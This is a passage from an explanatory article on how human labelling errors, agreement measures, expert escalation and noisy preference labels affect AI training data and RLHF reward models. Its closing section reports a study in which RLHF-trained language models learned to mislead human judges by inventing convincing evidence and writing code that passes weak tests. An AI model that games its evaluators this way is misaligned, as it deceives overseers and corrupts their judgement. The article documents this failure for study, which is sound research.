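where *β* measures the dislike of losses, *δ* measures how quickly extra money loses its appeal, and *α* measures how far people distort probabilities. With the average values that Geng and colleagues quote from earlier research (2.25, 0.88 and 0.69), a developer who sets the threshold at 0.75 would get answers only from people who are at least 92% sure. Under the doubling rule, people would hold back unless they were 74% sure. If the model is right, a developer should set the threshold lower than the confidence level it really wants.

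Shah and Zhou also tried their payments on Mechanical Turk, in nine tasks that included labelling images and transcribing speech. For each task, 35 people were paid per correct answer and could not skip questions, 35 had the skip option with the new bonus, and 35 also rated their confidence. Workers with the skip option made far fewer errors on the questions they answered, at similar or lower cost. In the five multiple-choice tasks, majority votes usually had fewer errors too, often by half or more, even though skipping left some votes missing.

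These results are the best direct evidence that the option can help real crowds, but Shah and Zhou call them preliminary. The labellers had only a few minutes with the bonus rule and may not have understood it. The experiment also changed the payment along with the option, so it can't show whether the option would have helped under ordinary pay.

### People who decline too often, and people who never do

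Survey researchers have argued for decades over whether a "no opinion" option spares people from inventing an answer or lets them avoid thinking of one. In *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality*, Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues (2002) analysed nine experiments in three household surveys. They found that people with the least education were the most likely to choose the option, and that people chose it more often when they put in little effort, when they answered in secret, and when the question came late in the survey. Leaving the option out didn't make the other answers less consistent over time or less responsive to a deliberate change in the question.

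This became the conventional wisdom, but *Estimating public opinion from surveys* (2024) argues that it should be reassessed. It also applies only partly to labelling, because a guess about which chemicals are safe to mix can be wrong, whereas a mildly held opinion is still an opinion. The finding about effort is more relevant, because labellers also get tired and may choose "don't know" more often towards the end of a long batch.

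A recent experiment with images of handwritten digits found little sign that people answer "unsure" just to save effort. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, had 480 people answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits an image might show. On average, 14% of the people who saw an ordinary image said "unsure" at least once, compared with 42% for images generated to be ambiguous. People who were just saving effort wouldn't have distinguished between the two kinds of image. However, Pavlovic and colleagues excluded anyone who failed any of three attention checks, so the least careful people weren't in the results.

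Overconfidence is harder to deal with than laziness. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) cites several studies in which labellers' confidence was usually a reliable guide to their accuracy, but also research showing that unskilled people tend to overestimate themselves. If unskilled labellers are overconfident, a "don't know" option can remove the more accurate labels. Suppose half of a crowd is right 70% of the time on difficult items and knows they are difficult, while the other half is right 60% of the time and feels sure. A randomly chosen label is then right 65% of the time. If the first half answers "don't know", only the second half's labels remain, and accuracy drops to 60%.

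The "don't know" button also doesn't prevent mistakes labellers make when they are sure of their answer. The labellers who thought mixing bleach and vinegar was an ordinary cleaning tip had no reason to press it.

### What happens to the agreement score?

A "don't know" option can raise agreement without making anybody better at labelling. In the earlier mix of easy and hard items, two labellers agree on 82% of the easy items and 52% of the hard ones, or 76% overall. If both answer "don't know" on every hard item and the developer treats those answers as missing, agreement rises to 82%, but a fifth of the items have no label.

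The alternative is to treat "don't know" as a third category, so that two people who both decline an item count as agreeing. The table compares the two methods, assuming the two ordinary labels are equally common. Scott's pi is in brackets.

| Hard items declined | "Don't know" as missing | "Don't know" as a category |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% (0.52) | 76% (0.52) |
| Each labeller declines a random half | 80% (0.60) | 73% (0.54) |
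| All | 82% (0.64) | 86% (0.78) |

When each labeller declines a random half of the items, percentage agreement rises under one method and falls under the other, even though the answers are the same. Counting "don't know" as a category also counts two people as agreeing when they decline the same item, so a pair who declined everything would have perfect percentage agreement.

How "don't know" answers are counted barely affects measured agreement when few people give them. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of how far language models could assist cyberattacks, had three people rate 430 items on an ordered scale and treated the 24 "uncertain" answers out of 1,290 as missing. Pairs of raters gave exactly the same rating 52.5% of the time. Counting "uncertain" as a category would have lowered this to 50.5%, because no two people were uncertain about the same item.

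The "don't know" option matters a great deal for the tweets. The first two labellers gave the same answer for 76% of the 1,000 tweets, but the first assigned a topic to only 602. Both must therefore have been unsure about at least 158 of the 760 tweets on which they matched.

A team can treat "don't know" as missing when it calculates agreement, which measures how much labellers agree when they are willing to label, or as a category, which shows whether they find the same items difficult. It can report both, as long as it also reports how often labellers declined, because 82% agreement means much less if a fifth of the items have been left out.

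A third option is to give uncertain answers partial weight. Pavlovic and colleagues turned each person's answers about an image into probabilities. If somebody said "yes" to 4 and "unsure" to 9, one version gave each digit a probability of one half, while another counted "unsure" half as much as "yes", giving two thirds to the 4 and one third to the 9. Models trained on the two versions scored within two percentage points of each other against the original labels, so the exact weight made little difference there.

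### Google's rule against skipping

In December 2024 Google stopped letting some of the people who rated its chatbot, Gemini, skip prompts outside their expertise. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which drew on reporting by TechCrunch, contractors at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic could previously skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. Under the new guidelines, they could not skip prompts that "require specialized domain knowledge", and had to rate the parts they understood and add a note saying that they didn't know the field. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing, or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form.

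One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the prompt to somebody better qualified. Google replied that raters also give useful feedback on style and format. It said their ratings, taken together, help measure how well its systems work but don't directly affect its algorithms. A spokesperson added that the new wording shouldn't necessarily make Gemini less accurate, because raters were judging only the parts they understood.

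Google's argument is reasonable if the form has separate questions for accuracy and presentation. A person who knows nothing about cardiology can tell that an answer is badly organised, and skipping would lose that judgement. But if the form has only one overall rating, a rater who can't check the facts can judge only the presentation, and a clear, confident, wrong answer will score well. The note helps only if somebody reads it or leaves that rating out of any measure of accuracy.

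Raters' accounts from 2025 suggest that the work didn't always follow the written rule. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, by the sociologist Antonio Casilli, reproduces a Guardian investigation from that September for which ten current and former GlobalLogic workers gave interviews. One experienced rater described getting several questions a day that he wasn't qualified to handle. He had recently been told to check the accuracy of answers about astrophysics and mathematics, subjects of which he had "no knowledge". Another worker, a writer by profession, had to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer. A third worker's time limit for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15, which left less time to look up an unfamiliar subject.

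No later change to the rule appears to have been reported. Google told the Guardian that the ratings are one of many aggregated data points and don't directly affect its algorithms or models. But aggregation won't remove mistakes that most of the people rating astrophysics answers share, as with the fluent mistranslations described earlier.

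## What happens when hard items are passed to someone better qualified?

When labellers disagree about an item, a developer can spend more on that item instead of buying extra labels for everything. In 2008 Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis showed that extra labels do more good on the items whose labels are least certain than when a developer spreads them evenly. In 2011 Wallace and colleagues had novices pass difficult items to expensive experts, and found that novices often know which items they are likely to get wrong. These are the usual routes:

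| Route | What triggers it | Who settles the label |
|---|---|---|
| Another label | Two labellers disagree | A third labeller from the same crowd |
| Flagging | A novice is unsure | An expert |
| Adjudication | Labellers disagree | A senior labeller or a panel |
| Discussion | Labellers disagree | The labellers themselves |

Teams often combine discussion with a tie-breaker, for example by sending on only the items that discussion fails to settle. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend settling disagreements only when a task has a single right answer, such as counting how often a name appears in a document. They retell the story of researchers who worked so hard for agreement on television violence that their categories rated *America's Funniest Home Videos* as violent as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. If viewers reasonably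 differ about what counts as violent, nobody is better qualified to decide for them.

### How much does an expert add?

Suppose two labellers with a skill of 0.80 label every item and make independent mistakes. They are both right on 64% of items, both wrong on 4%, and disagree on the other 32%. If the developer keeps the labels they agree on, and *q* is the chance that a dispute ends with the correct label, then

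final accuracy = 0.64 + 0.32*q*

| Who settles the disputes | *q* | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A coin toss | 0.50 | 0.800 |
| A third labeller of the same skill | 0.80 | 0.896 |
| An expert | 0.95 | 0.944 |

Asking a third labeller only when the first two disagree gives the same accuracy as a majority vote of three on every item, because a third vote can't change the result when the first two agree. But the developer buys an average of 2.32 labels per item instead of 3.

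Whether the expert is worth hiring depends on the price. Taking five votes per item would give an accuracy of 0.942, almost the same as with the expert route, and a developer who stops as soon as three people agree needs only 3.6 labels per item on average. The expert route is therefore cheaper than voting if an expert's label costs less than about five ordinary ones. If it costs less than about three, the developer might as well have the expert label everything.

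### Mistakes that nobody disputes

That comparison assumes all items are equally hard. In the earlier mix, where labellers have a skill of 0.9 on 80% of items and 0.4 on the rest, the accuracy of voting never gets much above 0.857. If two labellers label each item and an expert settles their disagreements, the expert sees 24% of items and accuracy is 0.908.

Out of 1,000 items, 92 still have the wrong label. The expert mislabelled 12 of these, which are the only errors a better expert could prevent. The other 80 never reached the expert because both labellers chose the same wrong answer, and 72 of those 80 are hard items.

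A developer therefore needs to check some of the items on which labellers agreed. If the expert checked a random 200 of them, they would dispute about 29 labels and be right in 20 of those cases. The developer could then look for a pattern in the mistakes. If most involve household chemicals, every item about household chemicals can go to the expert, whether or not the labellers agreed on it. If the developer could identify all the hard items this way, the expert would see 34% of items instead of 24%, and accuracy would rise to 0.975.

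### Written arguments

Discussion can replace an expert if the person who is right can convince the others. *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) tested this on Mechanical Turk, where workers judged whether a sentence showed that someone had lived in a place. The guidelines had some surprising rules. For example, a president counts as having lived in the country they lead, but working in a place doesn't count as living there. The researchers used 20 sentences that earlier workers had found especially difficult.

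In one experiment, 51 workers only gave answers, and 59% of these were correct. Another 116 had to explain each answer, then read an argument for the opposite answer and decide whether to change their minds. Their final answers were 71% correct. Their first answers were already 66% correct, so more than half of the gain came before they read any opposing argument. Having to explain an answer may make people think harder about it.

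Arguments can also mislead. In an early prototype, bad arguments drew almost as many workers away from correct answers as good ones drew towards them. When the researchers wrote the arguments themselves, workers changed their answers 46% of the time instead of 20%, but the changes weren't noticeably more likely to be corrections.

Drapeau and colleagues dealt with this by keeping only workers whose explanations scored as relatively complex on a readability formula. With that filter, the full procedure labelled 84% of the sentences correctly. For the same money, a plain vote was right on 58% and a vote weighted by estimated skill on 64%. The votes stopped improving after three or four workers, as they would for items most people get wrong.

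The correct answer for all 20 sentences was "yes". Anything that made workers more likely to say "yes" would have raised their scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether arguments would also correct people who wrongly say "yes".

### Live discussion

A worker who reads a written argument can't ask its author a question. In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) put pairs of workers who disagreed into a live chat. They also gave each rule in the guidelines a short name so workers could cite it when arguing. On 23 sentences, including the 20 from *MicroTalk*, chatting raised workers' average accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for written arguments. The groups were small, with 38 people chatting and 12 reading arguments.

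Each chat took about 225 seconds of workers' time, including some spent waiting for replies, while reconsidering an answer after reading an argument took 14 seconds. The two workers in a chat earned 50 cents each, so a chat cost a dollar. An expert who could settle the same dispute for less than that would be the better choice.

In a second test, 12 workers solved seven word puzzles, choosing from a list the word that best fitted some clues without fitting others. Discussion raised their accuracy from 66.7% (56 of 84 answers) to 98.8% (83 of 84). The researchers had made sure that each puzzle had one best answer, so a winning argument always existed. Workers could also carry an answer from one chat to the next, so the 83 correct answers are not independent. One worker told a partner that they had first chosen "window", until somebody else made a good case for "bridge".

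### Which disputes can discussion settle?

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, compared two tasks: labelling sentences about where people had lived or died, and the more subjective task of deciding whether Amazon reviews were sarcastic. They formed groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two, and some groups later lost a member. Members used pseudonyms and exchanged comments in two rounds. Each then gave a final answer without seeing the others', and could choose "irresolvable".

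Discussion made people's answers more accurate on the sentences with known answers. Two comparison groups reconsidered their answers without discussion, one after seeing how others had voted and the other without seeing the votes. Neither group improved detectably. This suggests that people benefit from hearing reasons, not just from learning that somebody disagrees. However, each comparison group had about 25 people, so the study could have missed a small improvement.

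Groups were less likely to settle a dispute if members attributed it to a vague definition, contradictory evidence or personal taste. Among the disputes they settled, they were more likely to reach the correct answer if members blamed missing context, and less likely if members thought the item needed expertise. These patterns come from only 25 sentences with known answers, but they make sense. A colleague can point out that somebody has assumed a fact that isn't in the sentence. If nobody in the group has the necessary knowledge, discussion won't supply it, and the item should go to an expert.

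Groups that started with a two-to-one split settled on the majority's initial answer about half the time. Schaekermann and colleagues see this as evidence that people weren't simply following the majority. But the other half includes groups that never agreed, so this result doesn't mean that a lone dissenter is as likely to win as a pair.

### Using disagreement to repair definitions

If labellers disagree because a category is vague, an expert can settle each item, but labellers will keep disagreeing about similar ones. *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) uses disagreements to find the gaps in a category's definition.

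Suppose a developer wants photographs of cats, and the instructions don't mention lions or cartoon cats. Several workers label each photograph, and the label stands if they agree. If they don't, they explain their choices, read one another's explanations and sort the disputed photographs into groups with names such as "lion" or "cartoon". The developer then makes one decision for each group instead of one for each photograph.

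Grouping disputed photographs costs more than ordinary labelling at first, but a developer who later changes their mind about how to label lions can relabel the whole group without hiring anyone. It also avoids rejecting the work of honest labellers who read an incomplete instruction differently. It can't find gaps in the instructions that nobody notices, because a photograph enters a group only if people disagree about it.

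### Three specialists and 1,813 eyes

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Doctors grade it from photographs on a five-step scale, from no disease to the most severe form. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists separately graded 1,813 usable photographs, then discussed every photograph they had graded differently until they all agreed.

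Discussion changed the majority's grade on 113 photographs, or 6%, and made the grade more severe on 97 of them. After discussion, the specialists graded 210 photographs as moderate or worse. The majority had missed 25 of these, or 11.9%, and had seen no disease in 22 of the 25. Each specialist working alone had missed between 18% and 26% of the 210.

Many disagreements were about small details, which one person can point out to the others. Early signs of the disease include microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in blood vessels. They are easy to overlook, and dust on a lens can look like them. The specialists also found that the official definitions left some boundaries unclear, and agreed on more precise definitions.

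The 11.9% figure assumes that the group's final grade is correct. The same three people had given the original grades, and they discussed only the photographs they had disagreed on. If all three had missed the same microaneurysm, it would still be missing from the final grade.

Krause and colleagues also built a model to grade photographs. They trained it on more than 1.6 million images with ordinary labels and used just 3,737 adjudicated ones to choose settings such as image resolution. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. For moderate or worse disease, AUC rose from 0.942 with an earlier model to 0.986 with the new one. Adjudication can't account for the whole gain, because the new model also had more training images, higher resolution and a newer design. The researchers didn't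 tune the same model on majority votes for comparison.

The results on image resolution are stronger evidence that adjudication mattered. For mild or worse disease, higher resolution raised AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 when the researchers used adjudicated labels as the answer key, but by less than 1% when they used majority votes. A team with only the votes might have decided that sharper images weren't worth the extra computing.

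Specialists' time is expensive, so some researchers look for ways to adjudicate only part of a dataset. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) trains a small neural network on adjudicated X-rays to predict, from two readers' original labels, the label they would settle on after resolving their differences. Such a network can learn that one reader is usually too cautious about a particular disease, but it can't pick up a detail that one of them overlooked, because its input is only their labels and not the image.

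### Errors that people had agreed to pass

Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, did recheck some items on which labellers had agreed. Medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers checked chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases for factual errors, section by section, and the language model GPT-5 then did the same. Cecil and Freedman sent 834 sections to medical experts and professional fact-checkers, mostly because people had disagreed with one another or with GPT-5. In 389 of these, no labeller had reported an error but GPT-5 had.

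People had passed 389 of the 834 sections. The medical experts found errors in 703 of the 834, and the fact-checkers in 629. Even if the experts found errors in all the other 445 sections, they must also have found errors in at least 258 of those that people had passed. A team that escalated only disagreements between people would have missed all of these sections.

But the experts may have been too ready to find fault. A person or GPT-5 had already flagged nearly every section they received, and they read comments describing the supposed error before making a final decision. They didn't judge a random sample of unflagged sections, so it's unclear how often they would find errors in ordinary text. They also had trouble agreeing on which sections were sound. Two experts judged 114 of the sections and agreed on 81%, but mainly because both usually said there was an error. Of the 24 sections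 that at least one expert judged sound, both judged only two sound.

### When the more forceful person wins

The discussion experiments took place under favourable conditions. Workers were strangers typing to each other, and the researchers offered bonuses for correct final answers. Meetings between colleagues can go differently. In the 2025 Guardian investigation that Casilli reproduces, a contract rater for Google said that two people whose ratings differed had to hold a consensus meeting, in which "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". Casilli told the newspaper that working together can improve accuracy, but that people with more cultural capital or motivation may sway the result.

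One rater's account can't show how common this is. But if forcefulness is unrelated to being right, *q* in the earlier formula is 0.50 and the final accuracy is 0.80, which is no better than one labeller's. The developer would have paid for a second labeller and a meeting without getting more accurate labels.

Schaekermann and colleagues found that groups were more likely to agree, and to agree on the correct answer, when some members wrote much more than others. The person who writes most may be the one who has found the evidence.

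Consensus meetings also make agreement scores meaningless unless the team calculates them from the original labels. Two labellers with a skill of 0.80 agree on 68% of items before a meeting and 100% afterwards, even if the louder person prevailed rather than the better argument. Only the 68% comes from independent labels and indicates whether two other people would give the same labels, so teams need to store each person's first answer.

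To check how reliable labels reached through discussion are, a team can give the same items to two separate groups and compare their final answers. The two groups don't influence each other the way members of the same group do.

### Language models first, people second

Many projects, including the CrowdAgent system described earlier, now have language models label everything and pay people to look only at the uncertain items. *Quickly creating NER data with Vibe NLP* (Honnibal, 2026) describes a version for marking names of people, companies and software tools in text. Three to five freely available models label the text, and a form of Dawid–Skene combines their labels and estimates how certain each one is. A person then spends 10 to 20 minutes on the least certain items. The final labels had 50% to 60% fewer errors than those from GPT 5.6 Sol, a more expensive commercial model. The two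 test sets were small, and Honnibal's company sells software for this kind of work.

The weakness is the same as with two human labellers. If the models confidently make the same mistake, the item never reaches a person. Cecil and Freedman's results give some idea of how much this could matter. GPT-5 had passed 173 of the 703 sections in which medical experts found errors, so a team that showed experts only the sections GPT-5 flagged would have missed about a quarter of them. The true share missed may be higher, since the experts saw hardly any sections that both people and GPT-5 had passed.

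Other projects have people review every label a model suggests. For the *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease* (2026), a language model extracted findings from radiology reports, and three radiologists checked each set of findings against the images. Each radiologist could see the model's answers but not the other radiologists'. All three may accept a suggestion that is plausible but wrong, so their judgments aren't fully independent either.

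When people review a model's labels, the number of corrections doesn't measure how accurate the labels were. In *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025), people reviewing images of Indian traffic changed about 7% of the labels a model had given to objects. The model may have been right about the other 93%, or reviewers may have missed some of its mistakes. The project could find out by having a few people label a sample without seeing the model's labels.

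Skipping expert review is riskier. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had two experts check labels that software had extracted from written reports for two public collections of chest X-rays. Each expert agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels. The software probably caused some of the errors, such as confusing lung cancer with cancer that had spread from elsewhere. But the experts also disagreed with each other on 47 images, and on 40 of these, one accepted the label while the other saw no disease or couldn't make it out. The study attributes these disagreements to poor image quality. A more senior radiologist might not do any better with such an image, and the patient's records or another scan would be more useful.

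## What do noisy labels do to a model trained on them?

Some wrong labels survive voting, weighting and expert review and end up in the model's training data. The harm they do depends on their pattern as well as their number. Suppose a filter learns from 1,000 chatbot answers that recommend mixing bleach and vinegar. If labellers mislabel 20% of them at random, about 800 are still labelled "harmful", and the filter learns to flag such answers. If 95% of labellers don't know that the mixture releases chlorine gas, about 950 are labelled "harmless", and the filter learns to let such answers through. As with voting, collecting more labels from the same people wouldn't help.

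Random labelling errors matter more when examples are scarce. If a rare hazard has only three examples, most of their labels could easily be wrong, just as a majority vote of three people is wrong more often than a majority vote of eleven.

### Why people's errors do more damage than random ones

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, compared workers' labelling errors with artificial ones. They used CIFAR10N, the set of small photographs mentioned earlier, which has labels from three workers for each picture. They trained the same kind of neural network on different versions of the workers' labels and on artificial labels with the same rates of confusion between categories. For example, if workers labelled a certain share of trucks as cars, the researchers gave the same share of trucks that wrong label in the artificial set, but chose the trucks at random.

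| Training labels | Share wrong | Accuracy with workers' errors | Accuracy with random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels, taken as correct | 0% | 92.9% | – |
| Majority of three workers | 9% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| One worker per photograph | 17% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| A wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40% | 77.7% | 86.7% |

With 9% of labels wrong, random errors lowered the network's accuracy by less than one point, while the workers' errors lowered it by five. People tend to mislabel misleading pictures, such as a blurred truck that looks like a car. Similar pictures then get the same wrong label, and the network can learn a rule from them. Networks can also memorise individual wrong labels, and Wei and colleagues found that networks memorised the workers' errors more easily than random ones.

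### Models that learn the labeller

A model can also learn the habits of the people who produced its data. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) examines three language datasets in which crowd workers wrote both the examples and the answers. A few workers wrote most of each dataset. In OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, one person wrote 24%.

Geva and colleagues raised a model's accuracy on OpenBookQA from 52.2% to 56.4% by adding the writer's identity to each question. Models could also often identify the most productive writers from the text alone. When they tested a model on questions from OpenBookQA workers whose writing wasn't in the training data, accuracy was up to 23 points lower than with a random split of the data.

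To check whether the new workers had simply written harder questions, Geva and colleagues took each of the five most productive workers in turn, kept that worker's questions out of training, and then added a small share of them back. Accuracy on the worker's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and a second dataset, so the model had done worse because it hadn't been trained on that person's style. The effect was marginal on the third dataset, which was much larger and had more writers.

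Labellers who only choose between two answers leave fewer traces in the data, because they don't write the text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, tested this for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Their reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers whose data they were trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other labellers.

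### What flipped preferences do to a reward model

Developers call chatbot training with a reward model reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Suppose people prefer the first of two answers with probability *p*, but slips reverse a fraction *ε* of the labels. The first answer then wins if people prefer it and the label stays as it was, or if they prefer the other and the label flips. The rate in the data is

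*p*(1 − *ε*) + (1 − *p*)*ε* = (1 − 2*ε*)*p* + *ε*

If the true preference is 90% (*p* = 0.9) and 20% of labels are flipped (*ε* = 0.2), the preference appears as 74% in the data. Training fits the difference in the reward model's scores to the log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), so the difference falls from 2.20 to 1.05, by about half.

| True preference | Preference with 20% flipped | True difference in reward | Inferred difference |
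|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

A model trained on noisy labels still scores the better answer higher as long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped, but the flips shrink large differences in score more than small ones. If 99% of people would reject a dangerous answer and 60% would reject a clumsy one, the penalty for danger should be about eleven times the penalty for clumsiness. With 20% of labels flipped, it is less than six times as large. The developer also needs about 2.8 times as many comparisons to detect a preference with the same certainty, because the flips shrink its distance from 50% to 0.6 times the original.

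In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) deliberately flipped labels in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. Flipping 16% of the labels halved the average gap between a small reward model's scores for preferred and rejected answers. Halving it for a larger model took 33%. The usual measure of quality, how often the reward model picks the preferred answer, hardly changed, dropping by less than one point with 10% of labels flipped.

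Wu then used the small reward models to choose the best of up to 64 chatbot answers, and scored the chosen answers with a reward model trained on unflipped labels. The more labels had been flipped, the less the chosen answers improved on a random pick. With half flipped, they did not improve on it, yet the corrupted reward model's own scores for them kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

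Which labels were wrong also mattered. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the closest scores nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the widest gaps left it largely intact. Real labellers wouldn't reverse every close pair, but they are most likely to make mistakes on those pairs.

### How often do people agree on preferences?

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reported that labellers comparing two summaries agreed 72% of the time. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% agreement among the people who supplied InstructGPT's training data. If every pair had one better answer and mistakes were independent, 72.6% agreement would mean that about 16% of labels were wrong, by the earlier formula for accuracy. Some disagreements are about taste, so the share of real errors could be smaller. For Anthropic's dataset, also from 2022, Wu cites 63% agreement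 between workers and researchers.

Agreement isn't consistently higher in recent papers than in earlier ones. *TaP* (2025), which generated preference data with language models, found that people agreed on nearly 80% of 300 sampled pairs. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people who judged which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed only 56% of the time, with an alpha of 0.118.

People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. When they had first called an answer only "slightly better", they chose it again in 17 of 29 cases, not much more often than chance. The researchers therefore tested their models only on pairs where somebody had found one answer "much better".

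Asking people to explain their choice may not reveal which preferences are firm. Wu had 50 people choose between chatbot answers and sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had picked it. They missed 91% of the swaps, and some praised the answer they had rejected. They couldn't see both answers side by side when explaining their choice, so this shows that they had forgotten what they chose, but not that they had chosen badly.

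### Should developers drop labellers who disagree?

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI selected labellers partly by how often they agreed with the researchers, with a flexible cut-off of 75%. But that same year, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic didn't filter on agreement, though they removed a few people who did very poor work.

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) traces such choices to different ideas of what labellers are for. Under the "extension" model, labellers apply the developer's own judgement to more cases than the developer has time for. A labeller who disagrees with the developer is then mistaken, so filtering makes sense. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers.

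Under the "evidence" model, labellers may know something the developer doesn't, so removing those who disagree discards information. Bai and colleagues, whom Coyne places under this model, let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and hoped that the varied data would be as useful as a smaller, more heavily filtered set.

Coyne's third model, "authority", gives labellers a right to decide how the chatbot behaves because they represent the public. The developer therefore needs a representative sample, and selecting people because they agree with the developer would make it unrepresentative.

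Many projects mix these ideas. Coyne points out that InstructGPT's labellers had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves it unclear whose idea of harmless they should apply. Coyne recommends splitting the work into separate questions and choosing a model for each. A developer could, for example, ask chemists whether an answer is accurate and a sample of the public whether it is offensive.

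The evidence that filtering labellers helps is weak. Ouyang and colleagues also hired people who hadn't taken the screening test, and those people agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened labellers did (77.3% against 72.6%). In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, leaving out the workers with the poorest agreement didn't help.

### Does filtering remove noise or minority views?

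Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should check whether labellers' preferences are stable before combining them. They examined the PRISM dataset, in which people scored chatbot replies, and the PluriHarms dataset, in which 100 people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful various requests were.

The researchers used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had scored, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (20%), as were 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%). The PRISM figure depends heavily on which pairs are included. It is 55% in an appendix that counts 43,933 pairs.

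Some of the inconsistencies are hard to defend. One person saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with the same friendly greeting three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls, and 0 to a reworded version. Somebody who doesn't know what boron does in a reactor may not have realised the two requests were alike. The PluriHarms comparison uses only seven pairs of prompts, and a single researcher judged which pairs meant the same thing.

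To study the effect of filtering, Ghafouri and colleagues used another measure. They sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation in that person's ratings of randomly chosen requests. A ratio near 1 means that the person's ratings varied about as much within a theme as they did across random requests.

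The more consistent half of the labellers rated requests 13 points more harmful on average. Removing the less consistent labellers changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

The 18.6% may overstate the effect. In a simulation with five labellers per prompt, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 PluriHarms prompts (about 11%) when all five came from the more consistent half of labellers, and for 11 prompts when all five came from the less consistent half. The 18.6% seems to combine both counts. There was also no comparison with dropping a random half of the labellers, which would have changed some close verdicts too.

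A bigger problem is that requests on the same theme can differ greatly in harm. Suppose one request asks how to recognise signs of self-harm and another asks for methods. A labeller who notices the difference might rate them 5 and 95, while one who misses it might rate both 90. The first labeller's ratings vary more within the theme and so may look less consistent. Filtering on consistency within themes could therefore remove careful judgements along with careless ones.

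Filtering out inconsistent labellers would also make the labels stricter, because those labellers are more permissive. This would remove noise if they were guessing, but a minority view if they sincerely think that fewer requests are harmful. Age, income, politics and other traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so the filter wouldn't obviously exclude one demographic group. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites research showing that majority voting can under-represent some groups.

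Giving people some of the same items again, as described earlier, is a better way to tell noise from stable opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. They leave open whether filtering on such checks would produce a better reward model.

### Rewarding answers that look right

Errors that labellers share do the most harm in preference training, because the chatbot learns to produce more of the answers that cause them. If labellers can't tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, both get the same reward, and the chatbot can score higher by becoming more convincing.

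Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this on questions about long passages and on programming problems. People judged answers a model gave before and after its training, with three minutes for each question or ten for each program. The 35 who judged answers to the questions were experienced readers, and the ten who judged the programs were students who knew the programming language well. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers.

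| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward based on people's judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward based on users' general preferences between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. With the first kind of reward, people's verdicts on the trained model's answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. The trained model invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Its programs were harder to read, so people relied on running a few tests, which faulty programs often passed.

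Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for answers that were actually correct. Those models became more accurate and, when wrong, misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than the training method, caused the problem. The models were small by current standards, and people with more time might have caught more errors. The programming reward came from automatic tests, which the researchers chose to imitate how people check code.

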